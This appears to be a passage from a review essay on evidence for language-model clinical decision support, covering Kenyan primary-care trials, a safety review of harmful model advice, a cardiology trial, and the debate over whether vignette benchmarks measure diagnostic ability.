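The strongest evidence about patients comes from Kenya. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 9,691 patients, run in 16 clinics around Nairobi from April to July 2025. The staff were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. For 52 of them, a language model generated advice from their notes as they worked, while 51 used the same record system without the model.

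Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the group with the model and 2.0 percent of those in the group without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the model. The uncertainty interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the difference could be due to chance. Adjustment can reverse the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread over the clinics. One clinic supplied 23 percent of the patients in the group with the model and 9 percent of the others. If treatment failed more often there, the raw figures would make the model look worse than it was.

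Experts also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that a clinical officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the model, and treatment plans improved by a similar amount. However, the notes also became more complete, and a fuller note can make the same diagnosis look better supported. An earlier study of 40,000 visits in the same network found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors with an almost identical tool.

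Better diagnoses might not noticeably change what happens to patients, since 98 percent of those in the trial had no treatment failure anyway. This also makes a benefit very hard to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference d between two groups, a trial needs roughly

patients per group = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average rate in the two groups. These are the numbers for three possible results:

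| Result to detect | Needed per group |
|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses rise from 57% to 82% | 54 |
| Treatment failures fall from 2.0% to 1.6% | About 17,700 |
| Deaths and hospital stays fall from 0.35% to 0.28% | About 100,000 |

The first row uses the strict scores from the Polish study, and the third starts from about the rate in the Kenyan trial. A trial that assigns clinical officers instead of individual patients needs even more patients, because those seen by the same officer tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial. The trial can rule out a large effect on treatment failure but not a small benefit, and it is far too small to rule out rare harms.

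*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a review of 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that had used such a system in 2024. Physicians judged the model's advice actively harmful in 115 visits, or 7.8 percent, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, which may overlap with those 115, the final notes fully removed a risk in the clinician's first version. The counts don't show whether the system did more good than harm, because one dangerous prescription can outweigh several small corrections.

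Specialists may catch more of the mistakes. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists used AMIE, a Google system. They found clinically significant invented details in 6.5 percent of its responses, but usually noticed them. Their assessments had fewer errors overall with AMIE than without it. The trial measured the quality of the assessments, so it doesn't show whether patients lived longer or had fewer heart attacks.

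### Whether vignettes measure diagnostic ability

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named for. Critics of vignettes argue that a diagnostic benchmark can lack it even when every reference diagnosis is correct, because reading a finished case is only part of diagnosing a patient. Goh and colleagues note that clinicians had selected and summarised the facts in each case in their own trial, so the scores don't measure skill at interviewing patients or collecting data. Brodeur and colleagues add that this preparation may make models look better than they would with ordinary records.

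The critics can also point out that GPT-5 did well on NEJM conferences after reading only about 40 words, which suggests that a good score doesn't always require reasoning through the case.

A correct diagnosis may not lead to good care either. In the Polish study, whether Doctorina named the reference diagnosis correlated only weakly with the quality ratings of its proposed tests (0.24) and treatments (0.14). In 23 cases it had the right diagnosis, but reviewers rated its tests or treatment below "good". In another 14 the diagnosis was wrong, but both ratings were good or excellent. This makes medical sense because a doctor who suspects pneumonia in the woman from topic 5 will still find the clot if they order a scan of her lung arteries, and she may die if a doctor correctly diagnoses the clot but sends her home.

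Some of these arguments are stronger than others. The correlations come from a single study in which most of Doctorina's ratings were near the top of the scale, which tends to make a correlation look weaker. The 40-word result is mainly a problem for published teaching cases and long lists of diagnoses. The missing interview is a more general problem, and Bean's study shows it can matter a great deal when the person supplying the facts has no medical training. It probably matters less when a doctor supplies them, as in the emergency records given to o1.

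The most direct check would be to put models with different vignette scores into similar clinics and see whether those with higher scores led to fewer errors. The Kenyan trial compared one tool with none, so it can't show this.

### The case for controlled cases

Defenders of vignettes reply that real patients can't provide some of the evidence a benchmark needs. A disease that affects one patient in 10,000 would appear, on average, about once in a trial the size of the Kenyan one, and one patient is too few to estimate how often a model misses the disease. A benchmark can include a hundred such patients. Hospital records can supply some of them too, but vignettes are often the only practical way to test a model on rare diseases.

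Written cases also allow comparisons on equal terms. Nkansah and colleagues could give the same 150 patients to Doctorina and four other models. In a clinic, the first doctor's treatment changes the patient, so a second doctor can't start from the same point, and a wrong diagnosis may never be discovered. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to limit the risk to participants, and recommend moving to more realistic tests once models succeed on these.

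This is a strong defence of vignettes as an early test. A model that misses a pulmonary embolism when the vignette lists the operation, the bed rest and the sore calf is unlikely to do better when it has to get those facts through its own questions. But a model that diagnoses the embolism from the vignette may still omit the question about the operation. Testing on equal terms makes a ranking fair, but doesn't make it relevant to a particular clinic, where the patients may have different diseases and the staff may use the model differently.

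Researchers could keep many of the advantages of controlled cases by giving several models the records of new patients before anyone knows the diagnosis, and withholding the models' answers from the doctors in charge. Every model would get the same cases, and none could have memorised the outcome. Carneiro considers a prospective study, which follows patients forward in time, the only way to settle the question of contamination. Researchers would still need a trial to find out whether doctors act on the advice and whether their patients benefit.
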